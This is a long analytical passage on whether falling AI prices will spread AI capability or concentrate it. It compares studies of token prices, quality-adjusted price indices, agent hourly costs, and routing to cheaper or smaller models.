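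Tabarrok argues that open models threaten the frontier companies less than it appears, because closed models are quickly getting cheaper too. Buyers benefit from this while the closed companies compete. But if cheaper closed models led developers to stop publishing weights, buyers would lose the alternative they would need if that competition faded.

Even if all four premises hold, they show only that people with small budgets will get today's abilities later. By then, people with large budgets will have something better. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates two effects of falling costs. The access effect lets more people reach a given level of performance, and the performance effect lets each person reach a higher level on the same budget. The paper writes performance as *p* = *f*(*i*), where *i* is the money invested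 and *f* improves each year. Since *f* improves for everyone, the biggest spenders stay ahead while old abilities spread. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker and colleagues, 2020) drew the same distinction for training data.

Pilz and colleagues wrote about the cost of training models, but the reasoning also applies to the cost of using them. If the price of every level of ability falls by the same factor each year, a difference in budgets becomes a delay:

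years behind = log(ratio of budgets) / log(yearly fall in price)

A firm that can spend 100 times as much as its rival on a task is two years ahead if prices fall tenfold a year, and almost three years ahead if they fall fivefold. Faster price cuts shorten this lead but don't remove it. Epoch AI describes a pressure that forces companies to keep improving their models, and those improvements keep giving the richer firm something new to buy.

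The spread view therefore depends on a fifth premise, which its holders seldom state, that using an ability a year or two late, or using the second-best model, is only a small disadvantage. Pilz and colleagues explain that this is likely when a task has a performance ceiling, as many do. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a better one is worth almost nothing. Sorting the landlord's repair tickets is probably similar, and once a cheap model does it correctly, a richer landlord gains nothing from a stronger one.

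Getting a capability late does more harm in contests such as the lawsuits and contract bids in the previous section, where even a small lead can pay very well. The argument that capability spreads is therefore persuasive for tasks where better models eventually stop improving the result, but much less so for contests.

### Why free tokens might still leave a divide

The view that price is not the main barrier starts from the fact that many people have access to AI but hardly use it. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives the fullest account of the pace of adoption. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, and they expect large effects that take decades to arrive.

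In their account, a new ability passes through four stages before it changes the economy. Researchers develop a model, companies build products on it, individuals learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own limit on how fast it can go. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference use the bar exam to illustrate the gap between a model and a useful product. AI can pass the exam, but lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions. For the last stage, he points to the electrification of factories. Owners who only replaced the steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came when they rearranged the factory and the work around many small motors, which took decades.

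Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, that "deployment is not diffusion." A company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but the release doesn't show how much they use it or what for. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on a given day. Some of the others may have had free plans with little access to those models, so the figure could reflect price as well as habit. Use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began choosing the reasoning model automatically, so that users no longer had to know it existed. This suggests that some barriers can fall quickly.

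Narayanan and Kapoor think better models won't remove some other barriers at all. American air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-20th-century technology even though the failure to modernise is enormously costly, and cheaper tokens wouldn't fix that either.

Adoption can be slow without being unequal, however. If everybody took 30 years to learn to use AI well, nobody would fall behind. Narayanan and Kapoor do expect inequality to be among AI's downsides, as it was with earlier technologies in capitalist societies, but their argument is mostly about pace. Research on the digital divide gives a reason to expect unequal adoption. *The intensified digital divide* recounts how scholars moved from asking who had the equipment to asking who could use it effectively, and found that the gaps largely followed existing social and economic inequality. The UN's trade and development body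 likewise says in *When connectivity isn't enough* that a community that gets online without digital skills or control of its own data misses most of the benefits.

Together, these sources support the argument that AI raises income only when people fit it into their work. That takes skills, usable data, reliable electricity, an internet connection and the authority to reorganise a workplace. Richer people, firms and countries have more of these, and lower token prices provide none of them. The income gap would therefore remain even if the models became cheap.

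The World Bank applies a similar argument to countries. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Mahler, Wang and Weber (2026) list four requirements: affordable internet, data in local languages, digital skills and computing power. They consider computing power less of an obstacle than it looks, because a country can buy it from abroad. In May 2025, people with internet access in high-income countries visited ChatGPT nearly 50 times as often as those in low-income countries. Part of the difference reflects the use of other AI services, but ChatGPT has a free version, so subscription prices alone can't explain a gap that large. Microsoft's researchers also found that the gap between rich and developing countries widened in early 2026, and they blame poor connections, weak digital skills and lack of electricity (The Star, *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says*, 2026).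 In much of Sub-Saharan Africa, the power fails several times a day (Global Voices, *A lack of electricity and internet access hinders AI adoption*, 2026).

Some of these barriers are also prices. In low-income countries, a 5-gigabyte mobile data package costs more than 15% of the average person's budget, and food already takes about 60%. Plain text needs very little data (at four characters a token, 5 gigabytes could carry over a billion tokens), so a text-only service could work on a much smaller package. Mahler and colleagues recommend "Small AI", simple applications that run on a phone with little or no connection, a position close to that of small-model supporters. Caribou's study of AI skills among young Africans also found that training wasn't enough for people held back by cost and access. Both sources suggest that money matters a great deal to the poorest users, though they spend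 it on phones and data before tokens.

The barriers view is strongest for comparisons between countries, or between people with and without a reliable connection. It is much less useful for comparing two law firms on the same street with equally skilled staff, one of which can afford ten times as many agents. Narayanan and Kapoor even lend the concentration view some support by observing that in law and scientific research, competition turns gains from AI into an arms race that produces little value for society. A rich firm may also be able to pay for both the tokens and the people who know how to use them.

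A government worried about token prices might subsidise access to frontier models, but Narayanan's slides recommend spending on AI literacy, workforce training, open data and energy supply instead.

### Where the three views part

The disagreement comes down to six questions:

1. Is AI getting cheaper? The spread view needs the cost per finished task to fall, and a lower price for a test score doesn't guarantee that. The concentration view expects users to keep spending more as they attempt harder tasks.
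2. Can smaller and cheaper models do the work? If they can handle all but a few steps, the frontier price affects only a small part of most systems. If the few remaining steps decide whether the whole task succeeds, it still matters.
3. How far do open-weight models trail, and what does it take to run them? A short lag helps only people who can run the model or rent it cheaply.
4. Can a few suppliers set prices or refuse access? Falling costs don't help a customer whose supplier keeps the savings or won't sell.
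5. Who buys frontier models now? If token prices are the main obstacle, people with similar skills and connections but different budgets should differ sharply in what they use. The barriers view expects large gaps even where a service is free.
6. Does a stronger model bring better results and higher earnings? If it rarely does, the concentration view fails at any price. If it often does and the advantage lasts, late access is costly and the spread view loses its fifth premise.

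## Whether AI is getting cheaper: a fixed level of ability against a finished task

Estimates of how fast AI is getting cheaper range from less than twofold a year to well over tenfold, mostly because researchers track the price of different things: a token, a given score on a test, the best model on sale, or a piece of work that a customer accepts. The price of a given score has fallen very fast, while the cost of using the best model has stayed high and by some measures risen. The price of accepted work matters most to the income gap but has the weakest data.

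### Launch prices and token counts

List prices, the easiest to find, are higher for current frontier models than for GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024. Hazy Research's *Cost Tracking*, a price table from a Stanford laboratory, lists GPT-4o at $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Claude Fable 5 launched at $10 and $50 in June 2026, as did GPT-6 Astra in September, and their current successors cost a fifth less. The example job from the first section, which reads 2 million tokens and writes 200,000, would have cost $7 on GPT-4o and $30 on GPT-6 Astra at launch. It now costs $24 on GPT-6.2 Astra, more than three times the GPT-4o figure. Prices haven't risen steadily, since GPT-4 cost more than GPT-4o.

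Prices for cheap models have hardly changed. According to the same table, GPT-4o mini cost 15 cents and 60 cents, while GPT-6 Luna, a far better model, costs 10 cents and 50 cents. Companies seem to keep the price of each tier fairly stable and improve the models, so price lists alone don't show most of the progress.

A cheaper tier can also catch up with an expensive one quickly. *AI agents* (2026), eChai Ventures' reading list for company founders, reports that OpenAI introduced GPT-6.1 Sol in the same month as GPT-6 Astra and said Sol nearly matched Astra at a fifth of the price. OpenAI was describing its own product, but if the claim is even roughly right, some buyers could have saved 80% by waiting a few weeks.

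Token prices are also a poor guide to which of two models costs less to use. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Zou, 2026) compared the list prices of eight reasoning models with their actual cost on twelve kinds of task, from competition mathematics to agent work. In 32% of the comparisons between two models, the one with the lower list price cost more in total, by as much as 28 times. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had a list price 80% lower than GPT-5.4's but cost 38% more to run on the tests, so it must have used roughly seven times as many tokens.

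Zou also ran the same question several times on the same model and found that the amount of reasoning text varied by a factor of up to 9.7. A company that makes thousands of calls can budget for the average, but a hobbyist who pays for ten may be charged much more than expected.

### The cheapest way to reach a set score

Roodman and his colleagues at Epoch AI avoided the problem of token counts by measuring the cost of a result. They chose a score on a test and tracked the lowest cost of reaching it over time. The cheapest option could be a new model, an old model at a lower price, or a strong model with a small reasoning budget. They did this for five tests covering mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess.

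The cost fell 47% a quarter on average. At that rate, a buyer pays 53% of the original price after one quarter and about 8% (0.53⁴) after four, which gives the figure of 13-fold a year.

The best-known example comes from GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that an OpenAI model could score 75% in January 2025 for about $0.30 a question. They call the model o3, but the date they give, January 31, fits the smaller o3-mini. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold fall in price.

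The price in this example fell much faster than average. At the average rate of 13-fold a year, it would have fallen about 47-fold in 18 months, not 725-fold. This is partly because prices fall fastest just after a score is first reached. Roodman and Bye estimate that they fall by 66% a quarter at first, or 75-fold a year, and by 32% a quarter two years later, or 4.7-fold a year. They suggest that the first company to reach a new level can briefly charge a premium, until competitors and better technology bring the price down.

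The rate also depends on the subject, and was 7- to 10-fold a year for game puzzles and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) reports that costs on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, changed little between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in mid-2026. A small firm waiting for one particular ability to become affordable therefore can't count on the average rate.

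Some of the fall in prices may reflect subsidies as well as better technology. Nils Lehr, a reader commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, pointed out that investors have let AI companies sell at a loss, and guessed that the curve would be much flatter if the figures included those losses. If he is right, the low prices are less likely to last, though buyers have still paid them.

In CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, Benjamin Dichter describes using a model to read about 10,000 scientific papers and identify which of them had reused certain neuroscience data. By August 2026 this cost a little over $100, or about a cent a paper. In March a model of the same ability would have cost several thousand dollars, and a year earlier no such model existed. The lower price let his company study all the papers instead of only a sample.

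Dichter measured ability with an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, in which agent tasks make up 34% of the score. At one level of the index, the cost per task fell 56-fold, from $1.22 in February 2026 to 2.2 cents in August. The index is closer to paid work than a science exam is, so this is some evidence that the fall isn't confined to exam questions. But Dichter also says that for his own coding he has nearly always chosen the more capable model and thought it worth the money, so the same person can benefit from falling prices on one job and still pay launch prices on another.

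### How much comes from hardware, algorithms and competition

Epoch AI's figures don't show why prices fall, and the reason affects whether the fall will last. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to separate the causes. Working at MIT, they combined test results with archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and fitted this equation:

log(cost of running the test) = *a* + *b* × logit(score) + *c* × time

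The logit stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, because going from 98% to 99% is usually harder than going from 50% to 51%. *c* measures how fast the cost falls among models with equal scores. In their main analysis, Gundlach and colleagues left out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price, since few buyers would have reason to choose it.

The cost fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold on a mock mathematics competition, which the researchers summarise as roughly 5- to 10-fold. To find the causes, they looked separately at open-weight models, which anyone can host. Hosts compete with each other, so their prices should stay close to their costs, and a faster fall among other models suggests that sellers are accepting smaller margins. For open-weight models alone, the cost fell 4.6-fold and 4.7-fold a year on the two tests. Dividing the overall figures by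 these gives the part due to competition. Chips deliver the same performance for about 30% less each year, which gives the hardware part, and the researchers attribute the rest to algorithms, a broad term that here includes better training data and distillation.

| Cause of the yearly fall | Science exam | Mathematics competition |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
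| More competition | 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| All three multiplied | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |

Algorithms account for the largest part on both tests, which differ almost entirely in the part credited to competition. That part is the least certain, because it is whatever remains after the comparison with open-weight models. If closed companies also found better methods and kept them secret, the calculation would count those as competition. Still, the split is encouraging for people who expect capability to spread, because costs would keep falling more than fourfold a year even if competition stopped reducing margins, provided that sellers passed the savings on.

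These estimates are very uncertain. The 90% interval runs from 2.4- to 11.5-fold for the science exam and from 5.3- to 25.9-fold for mathematics. On a test of fixing real software bugs, the closest of the three to paid work, the estimate is 4.7-fold, but it is based on 13 data points and its interval includes the possibility that prices rose.

Like Roodman and Bye, Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell fastest at the highest levels of ability. The price fell 31-fold a year for models in the highest band of GPQA scores, compared with 1.7-fold for those in the lowest. Simple abilities are therefore unlikely to get much cheaper, though they already cost very little.

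### An index of the whole market

Government statisticians usually use another method, the matched-model index, which follows the price of each product from month to month and averages the changes. This works well for milk but badly for AI, because most improvement in AI arrives in new models that cost about the same as the ones they surpass. If a company sells one model for $10 and later offers a much better one for $10, the index shows no change.

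Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built an index that allows for quality. Zhu, an economist at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected 21,024 list prices and estimated each model's capability from its scores on many tests. He then fitted this equation:

log(price per token) = *α* + *β* × capability + month effect

The coefficient *β* measures how much more sellers charge for a more capable model. The month effects measure how the price of a fixed level of capability changes over time. Economists use the same approach for computers, because a laptop that costs as much as last year's but runs twice as fast is in effect cheaper.

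From January 2025 to July 2026, the matched-model index fell by 0.07 log points a year, or about 7%. The quality-adjusted index fell by 0.51 log points a year, which is about 40% (*e*^−0.51 ≈ 0.60), or 1.7-fold. The average list price of the models on sale rose by 0.07 log points a year, but their capability improved by enough to count as a price cut of 0.58, leaving a net fall of 0.51.

An earlier version of the paper, from August, gave 0.10 and 0.73 log points. The second figure would mean a fall of about 52% a year, or 2.1-fold. Zhu dropped that figure because he had taken August 2026 prices from live web pages and prices for every earlier month from archived ones. The two sources listed largely different models, and the change of source caused the sudden fall in the index that month. Among 203 models that appeared in both July and August, the median price change was zero.

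The corrected index is still very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 0.89. It also depends on whether the test scores accurately measure ability. A model can score well because a test's questions leaked into its training data, and old tests have had more chances to leak into the training data of newer models. Zhu used ten tests to link older models to newer ones, and six of the nine he could check showed signs consistent with such a leak.

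Leaving out the six suspect tests hardly changed the ranking of the models (the correlation between the two rankings was 0.998), but it reduced the estimated yearly fall in price by 0.40 or 0.51 log points under two of his three ways of handling errors in the scores. Under the third, which he had chosen in advance, the reduction was only 0.17, small enough to be chance. The estimate can change even when the ranking barely does, because the index also depends on how far apart the models are. Without the six tests, the same gain in measured capability corresponded to about half as large a difference in price under the first two methods, so the improvement in models counted as a smaller price cut. Across all the versions, the fall is between 0.34 and 0.89 log points a year, or 29% to 59%.

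### Why the answers are so far apart

A 13-fold fall is 2.56 log points, five times Zhu's main estimate. Epoch AI looks only at the cheapest way to reach each score, while Zhu's index gives every listing equal weight, including overpriced models that hardly anyone uses. When Zhu examined 56 models with usage records from the marketplace OpenRouter, their quality-adjusted price fell by 1.94 log points (about 7-fold) during 2025, and by 3.07 (about 22-fold) when he gave more weight to the models people used most. Epoch AI's figure lies between the two. Zhu used a simpler method for this check and had only one marketplace's records, so it can't replace the main index, but it suggests that an unweighted average understates the fall for the models people choose.

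Zhu's main index also measures the price per token, so it misses the saving when a newer model needs fewer tokens. This probably explains much of the remaining difference. Even when he tracked only the cheapest model above a fairly high level of capability, the price per token fell 2.3-fold a year (0.84 log points).

The two measures differ most in 2026. Zhu's index didn't fall between January and July, while Dichter's cost per task fell 56-fold between February and August. Half of the total change in Zhu's index came in two months of 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data, so a few cheap releases can change the result a lot.

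Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task, by multiplying token prices by the number of tokens each model used on a fixed set of tests. He has withdrawn his first version's per-task result because the data don't establish it. He had only one token count for each model, from the summer of 2026, and applied it to every earlier month. The new estimates are too imprecise to show whether the price per task rose or fell, and they cover only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch AI's data, so they are not evidence against the 13-fold figure.

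The studies apply to different buyers. A customer who switches to the cheapest adequate model every few months gets close to Epoch AI's rate. One who stays with the same model, because its software depends on it or nobody has time to test another, gets the matched-model rate of 7% a year. Switching requires staff who can test models, and large firms are more likely to have them.

How fast prices fall also determines how long a rich buyer's lead lasts. By the formula in the previous section, a firm that can spend 100 times as much as its rival would be 22 months ahead if prices fall 13-fold a year, between two and three years ahead at Gundlach and colleagues' rates, and nine years ahead at Zhu's rate. Nine years is far too long for a rival that shops around, but it shows how much the spread view depends on people being able to switch.

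### The hourly cost of an agent

All of these studies track how the cost of a fixed level of ability falls over time. In December 2025, Ord asked how the cost of the best agents changes as they take on longer jobs. If an agent can do jobs three times as long and each costs three times as much, its cost relative to paying a person for the same work stays the same. If the cost rises faster than the length, the best agents become less competitive with people even as they become more capable.

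Ord used data from METR, which measures the length of a software task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Ord defined an agent's hourly cost as the cost of running it on a task of that length, divided by the length in hours. If a task that takes a person two hours costs $26 to run, the agent's hourly cost is $13, however fast it works.

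METR lets its agents use as much computation as they need to reach their best performance, and sometimes far more, so its total spending isn't a fair measure of cost. But it had published a chart showing how each model's time horizon grew with the amount spent on it. Ord drew lines of equal hourly cost across the chart and marked a "sweet spot" on each model's curve, where the hourly cost was lowest. Past that point, extra spending still lets an agent do longer tasks, but the gains shrink. He also marked a "saturation point", where spending 10% more increases task length by only 1%.

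At the task lengths where they were most cost-effective, the agents cost between 40 cents an hour (Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5) and $40 an hour (OpenAI's o3), compared with $120 for a human software engineer. They cost far more on tasks closer to the limits of their ability. Grok 4's cost rose to $13 an hour, while GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour ones. The most expensive was o3, at $350 an hour on tasks of an hour and a half, or $525 an attempt. Since o3 failed half the time, each success cost about $1,050 if attempts are independent, compared with $180 for an engineer.

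Models with longer time horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, both at the sweet spot and at saturation. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially. He concluded that METR's trend partly reflected growing spending, and that practical use of agents would increasingly lag behind what they could do in tests.

The evidence does not fully support the conclusion. Ord pointed out that he had data on only a few models, that METR had estimated the costs of some OpenAI models from the prices of an older one, and that he hadn't plotted hourly cost against release date, which he would need to do to show a change over time.

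The chart can also overstate costs, because it plots the most that an agent may spend on any one task, not what it usually spends. Suppose that raising the limit from $10 to $40 lets an agent finish some eight-hour tasks, which lifts its time horizon to two hours. Ord's method gives an hourly cost of $20, even if the agent normally spends $3 on a two-hour task. His dollar figures are therefore best taken as upper limits. The overstatement may also differ between models, which makes the trend doubtful too.

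His observation about each model's own curve holds up better against these objections. The last bit of an agent's performance costs much more than most of the performance before it. A firm with a large budget can pay for that last bit, while a start-up will usually stop near the sweet spot.

### Denain's reply

Jean-Stanislas Denain, who wrote Epoch AI's reply to Ord, used results from FrontierMath to support the claim that a given ability soon gets cheaper. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score 27% on the test at high reasoning effort. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million tokens at low effort.

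That is almost a ninefold drop in tokens in eight months. GPT-5.2's price per token was nearly three times higher, so the cost of the same result fell only about threefold, a rate of roughly fivefold a year. A buyer looking only at the price list would have seen an increase.

According to Epoch AI's reply, Anthropic also saved tokens by making Claude's reasoning much less wordy between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. Stronger models save tokens as well, because they need less effort to reach a score that was difficult for an older model.

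One score on one test can't establish a general rate. Epoch AI later found that FrontierMath costs changed little for a long stretch, so the result can depend heavily on the score and dates chosen. Mathematics problems are also very different from a week of office work, and Denain's warning about distilled models, which do unusually well on tests, applies here. Still, his estimate of 5- to 10-fold a year agrees with what Gundlach and colleagues found using far more models.

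Ord and Denain are both largely right, because Ord described what the best agents cost when they first appear, and Denain described what the same ability costs later. In one set of data, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of reaching a fixed score fell 5- to 10-fold a year, while the cost of running whichever model held the record rose 3- to 18-fold a year. If tokens get ten times cheaper but the next improvement takes a hundred times as many, the newest ability costs ten times as much.

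The rise in the cost of the frontier is based on only five to seven record-holding models per test, and the data end in November 2025. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both launched at lower token prices than the models they replaced, so the cost of the frontier doesn't have to rise every year. After adjusting for higher spending, the researchers found that models on the price-performance frontier improved only about half as fast on the science exam, but the adjustment made much less difference in mathematics and software. In mathematics, a model that cost 10 cents could roughly match the performance of a $1 model three months earlier.

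### What waiting saves

Copying a complex economic model's web interface costs $50,000 when an AI system can first do it. If the price falls 13-fold a year, the job costs about $3,850 after one year and $296 after two. Meanwhile, newer systems can do harder jobs, and a buyer who always wants the newest ability pays the launch price each time. In the table, the assumed launch price either stays at $50,000 or triples every year, the slowest rise in Gundlach and colleagues' range.

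| What the buyer pays for | At launch | A year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original job, price falling 13-fold a year | $50,000 | $3,850 | $296 |
| The original job, price falling 5-fold a year | $50,000 | $10,000 | $2,000 |
| The newest job, launch price steady | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| The newest job, launch price tripling | $50,000 | $150,000 | $450,000 |

If prices fall at the 13-fold annual rate, someone who wants the original job done pays less than a hundredth of the original price after two years. Someone who wants the best AI available pays either as much as before or nine times more. Whether AI is getting much cheaper therefore depends on which of these the buyer wants.

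A firm with $5,000 to spend can afford the original job after about 11 months at that rate, and one with $500 after about 22. The wait could be shorter if the price falls fastest at the start, as Roodman and Bye found. If the rate of decline slows steadily over two years, from 75-fold a year to 4.7-fold, the job costs about $1,300 after one year and $140 after two. A year's delay may be only a nuisance for a firm that wants to rebuild its own web interface, but it's much worse for one that wanted to be first to sell the product.

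### When checking costs more than tokens

None of these price trends includes the cost of a person checking the work. A commenter on Roodman and Bye's article argued that, counting retries and human approval, the price of finished work would fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year. Nobody has yet published a good series of such prices, but the first section's formula for the cost per finished task, which includes checking and failed runs, shows what to expect.

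In this example, the $24 run on Claude Fable 5.2 has an invented success rate of 80%, and only the token cost falls, by a factor of 13 each year.

| Cost of checking one run | Now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $30.00 | $2.31 | $0.18 |
| $20 | $55.00 | $27.31 | $25.18 |
| $60 | $105.00 | $77.31 | $75.18 |

The buyer gets the whole 13-fold saving when a computer can check the work for free. If someone has to read each result, at $20 a check, the price of a finished task halves in the first year and then almost stops falling. A better success rate helps only a little, since the task would still cost just over $20 after two years even if every run succeeded. After that, only cheaper checking can lower the price much, for instance if a second model does most of it reliably.

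This changes who gains from cheap tokens. A developer in Dakar pays the same $24 for a run as one in Zurich, but can probably hire someone to check it for less. If a check costs $4 in Dakar and $20 in Zurich, a finished task costs $35 in Dakar and $55 in Zurich. After two years of falling token prices, it costs about $5 in Dakar and $25 in Zurich. These figures are invented, and they assume that the checkers are equally skilled and that both developers can wait for the cheaper model. Under those assumptions, the percentage saving from working in Dakar would grow as token prices fell.

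## Whether smaller and cheaper models can do the work

A builder who can't afford the best model, and can't wait for its price to fall, can give some or all of the work to a cheaper one. This often works for short steps that are easy to check. It works much less well for long jobs, where small differences in reliability add up, and for tasks that even the best models rarely finish.

A cheap model isn't always small. GPT-6.2 Sol costs a quarter as much per token as OpenAI's flagship, but nobody can run it on a laptop. Most current tests compare mid-priced models like it with flagships, so they provide only weak evidence about models that fit on a consumer device.

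### Routing and cascades

Routing means sending each request to the cheapest model expected to handle it. To train a router, a builder runs a sample of past requests on a cheap model and a strong one and marks which answers were acceptable. The router, often a small language model itself, learns to predict from the text of a new request whether the cheap model will succeed. The builder then sets a minimum predicted chance of success, such as 90%, and requests that fall below it go to the strong model. A lower minimum saves more money but lets more bad answers through.

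A cascade tries the cheap model on every request, checks the answer and passes the failures to the strong model. The builder pays for the cheap attempt every time but doesn't have to guess in advance whether it will work. Trying the cheap model first saves money if

cost of a cheap run + cost of checking it < *p* × (cost of a strong run + cost of checking it)

where *p* is the cheap model's success rate. Take the first section's invented rate of 60% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, at $6 a run, with Claude Fable 5.2 at $24 as the fallback. If checks are free, the cascade lowers the average cost from $24 to $15.60 ($6 plus 40% of $24). If each check costs $20, it lowers the cost only from $44 to $43.60.

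FrugalGPT, a cascade that Chen, Zaharia and Zou built at Stanford in 2023, matched GPT-4 at up to 98% lower cost. RouteLLM, a router from Berkeley in 2024, more than halved costs in some cases with little loss of quality. Both systems worked mostly on single questions or short exchanges, which are much easier to route than an agent's work.

More recent tests are harder. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) covers 33 models in two pools. The first pool has 20 small models of about 7 billion parameters each and tests whether a router can combine their different strengths. The second has 13 flagship models from eight providers, with large differences in ability and price, and tests how much money routing saves.

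*HAPS* (2026) reports a router that chooses between models of 8 billion and 14 billion parameters on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one document. The researchers scored routers with this formula:

reward = *α* × performance − *β* × cost

When cost carried 80% of the weight, most rival routers did little better than the smaller model alone, at about 35 points out of 100. HAPS scored 41.8 at the lowest cost. That is a real improvement, but many answers are still wrong, so it mostly helps builders who can tolerate errors.

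Agents add another problem, because a failed step can lead to more steps. *ProgRouter* (2026) tested teams of agents on programming, mathematics and question answering, using energy consumption as the measure of operating cost. Very small models, including one with half a billion parameters, used a lot of energy in total because the agents kept repeating steps after failures. Most teams that used one model throughout exceeded the study's energy limit, and the few that stayed within it solved fewer tasks. Choosing a model at each step gave the best results within the limit.

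The most recent result, in Nambiar's *Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost* (2026), comes from a benchmark of banking tasks, which is closer to ordinary business use. Nambiar adapted the instructions to each model, because the same prompt can cause different failures in different models. In one configuration, he also sent difficult situations to a larger model. He measured success on held-out tasks. At 7% of the inference cost, the $24 example job would cost $1.68.

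Nambiar's costs exclude developer time. At the $120 an hour that Ord used for a software engineer, a 40-hour week of tuning costs $4,800, and the builder has to run about 215 jobs to recover that cost. The method also needs a way to tell successful runs from failed ones. A benchmark provides one, but many businesses would have to pay someone to check the runs.

Training a router has a similar fixed cost. Suppose a firm reruns 1,000 past jobs on Kimi K3.1 Pro at $6 each and pays $20 to check each result, which costs $26,000 in total. If the router then sends 60% of new jobs to Kimi instead of Claude Fable 5.2, the firm saves an average of $10.80 a job and recovers the cost after about 2,400 jobs. That takes three days for a firm with 1,000 jobs a day, but more than four years for one with ten a week, and both models will be obsolete by then. *Routing Should Pay for Itself* (2026) proposes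 training routers on sparse labels to reduce this cost. Small builders can also use a router that someone else trained, as ChatGPT's users did when GPT-5 began choosing the reasoning model for them.

### Fine-tuned models and groups of weak agents

Fine-tuning lets a builder use a small model in place of a stronger one for a single repetitive task. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* argues that this suits agents because coordinating tools and moving data usually limits them more than a lack of broad knowledge does. It proposes keeping large models for answering questions that link several facts, making safety-critical judgements and synthesising very long texts.

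Specialised models handle unusual cases poorly. The landlord's model, trained to extract an address, a fault and an urgency level, might turn a tenant's threat to sue into a repair ticket for a broken boiler. The landlord's program therefore needs a rule for spotting emails that don't fit and sending them to a person or a larger model. Each new kind of email may also require more training examples.

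Another option is to run a weak model many times. Running the example job once on Claude Fable 5.2 costs as much as running it 80 times on GPT-6 Luna. If Luna succeeded only 5% of the time, 80 independent runs would have a 98% chance of at least one success, but the builder would still need a cheap test to identify a successful run.

Without such a test, the agents can vote. On a yes-or-no question, the majority of three independent agents is right 78% of the time if each agent is right 70% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers accuracy to 35%. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the benefit of both methods. A group of weak agents is therefore a good substitute for a stronger model when problems are hard to solve but easy to check, but not when the problems are beyond every agent in the group.

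Developers often combine strong and weak models. *I Am an Anthropic Guy. GPT-6 Astra Made Me Resubscribe to Codex* (Jozefiak, 2026) describes a personal agent in which Claude Fable 5 plans and coordinates while smaller models do most of the work. This limits how much text the expensive model writes, but the whole system still depends on its plan.

### How many calls a small model could take over

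In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, Belcak and colleagues estimated the share of calls to large models that specialised small models could reliably handle in three open-source agents. Their estimates were about 60% for MetaGPT, which imitates a software company with a team of agents, 40% for Open Operator, which automates tasks in a web browser, and 70% for Cradle, which operates ordinary programs by reading the screen and clicking.

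These figures are judgements about which calls look routine. Belcak and colleagues didn't replace the models with smaller ones and measure the results, so the figures can't show how many tasks the agents would still finish.

Even if the estimates are right, the savings are limited. If every call costs the same on the large model and Luna takes over the routine ones, the $24 job would cost $9.78 with MetaGPT's share of routine calls, $14.52 with Open Operator's and $7.41 with Cradle's. The saving would probably be smaller, because the calls left to the large model include planning and debugging, which tend to use more tokens than routine ones.

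Small models have improved since 2025, so the shares may now be too low. But the *ProgRouter* result suggests a limit, at least for the smallest models. A call that a small model gets wrong can cost more than it saves if the agent has to repeat several steps. A better test of the estimates would be to swap in small models, count the finished tasks and include the cost of every retry.

### Mid-priced models against flagships

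For models that run in data centres, the current evidence is much better. Artificial Analysis combines about ten tests into its Intelligence Index and measures the average cost of a task. The table compares pairs of OpenAI models using three Artificial Analysis articles, *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026), *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Sol was OpenAI's top tier in July and became the middle tier when OpenAI released Astra.

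| 2026 | Cheaper model | More expensive model | Scores | Cheaper model's cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol | 51 and 59 | About 20% as much |
| July | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Sol | 55 and 59 | About 50% as much |
| September | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | 1 point apart | 22% as much ($0.72 and $3.26) |
| November | GPT-6.2 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | 57 and 57 | About 15% as much |

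The September result is the best evidence that a cheaper model can substitute for a flagship, because GPT-6 Astra was still OpenAI's flagship then. A buyer who accepted a score one point lower saved more than three quarters of the cost. In November, GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's score, but OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same day, and it scored 62, five points higher than Sol. The 15% figure therefore partly reflects how quickly a fixed level of ability gets cheaper.

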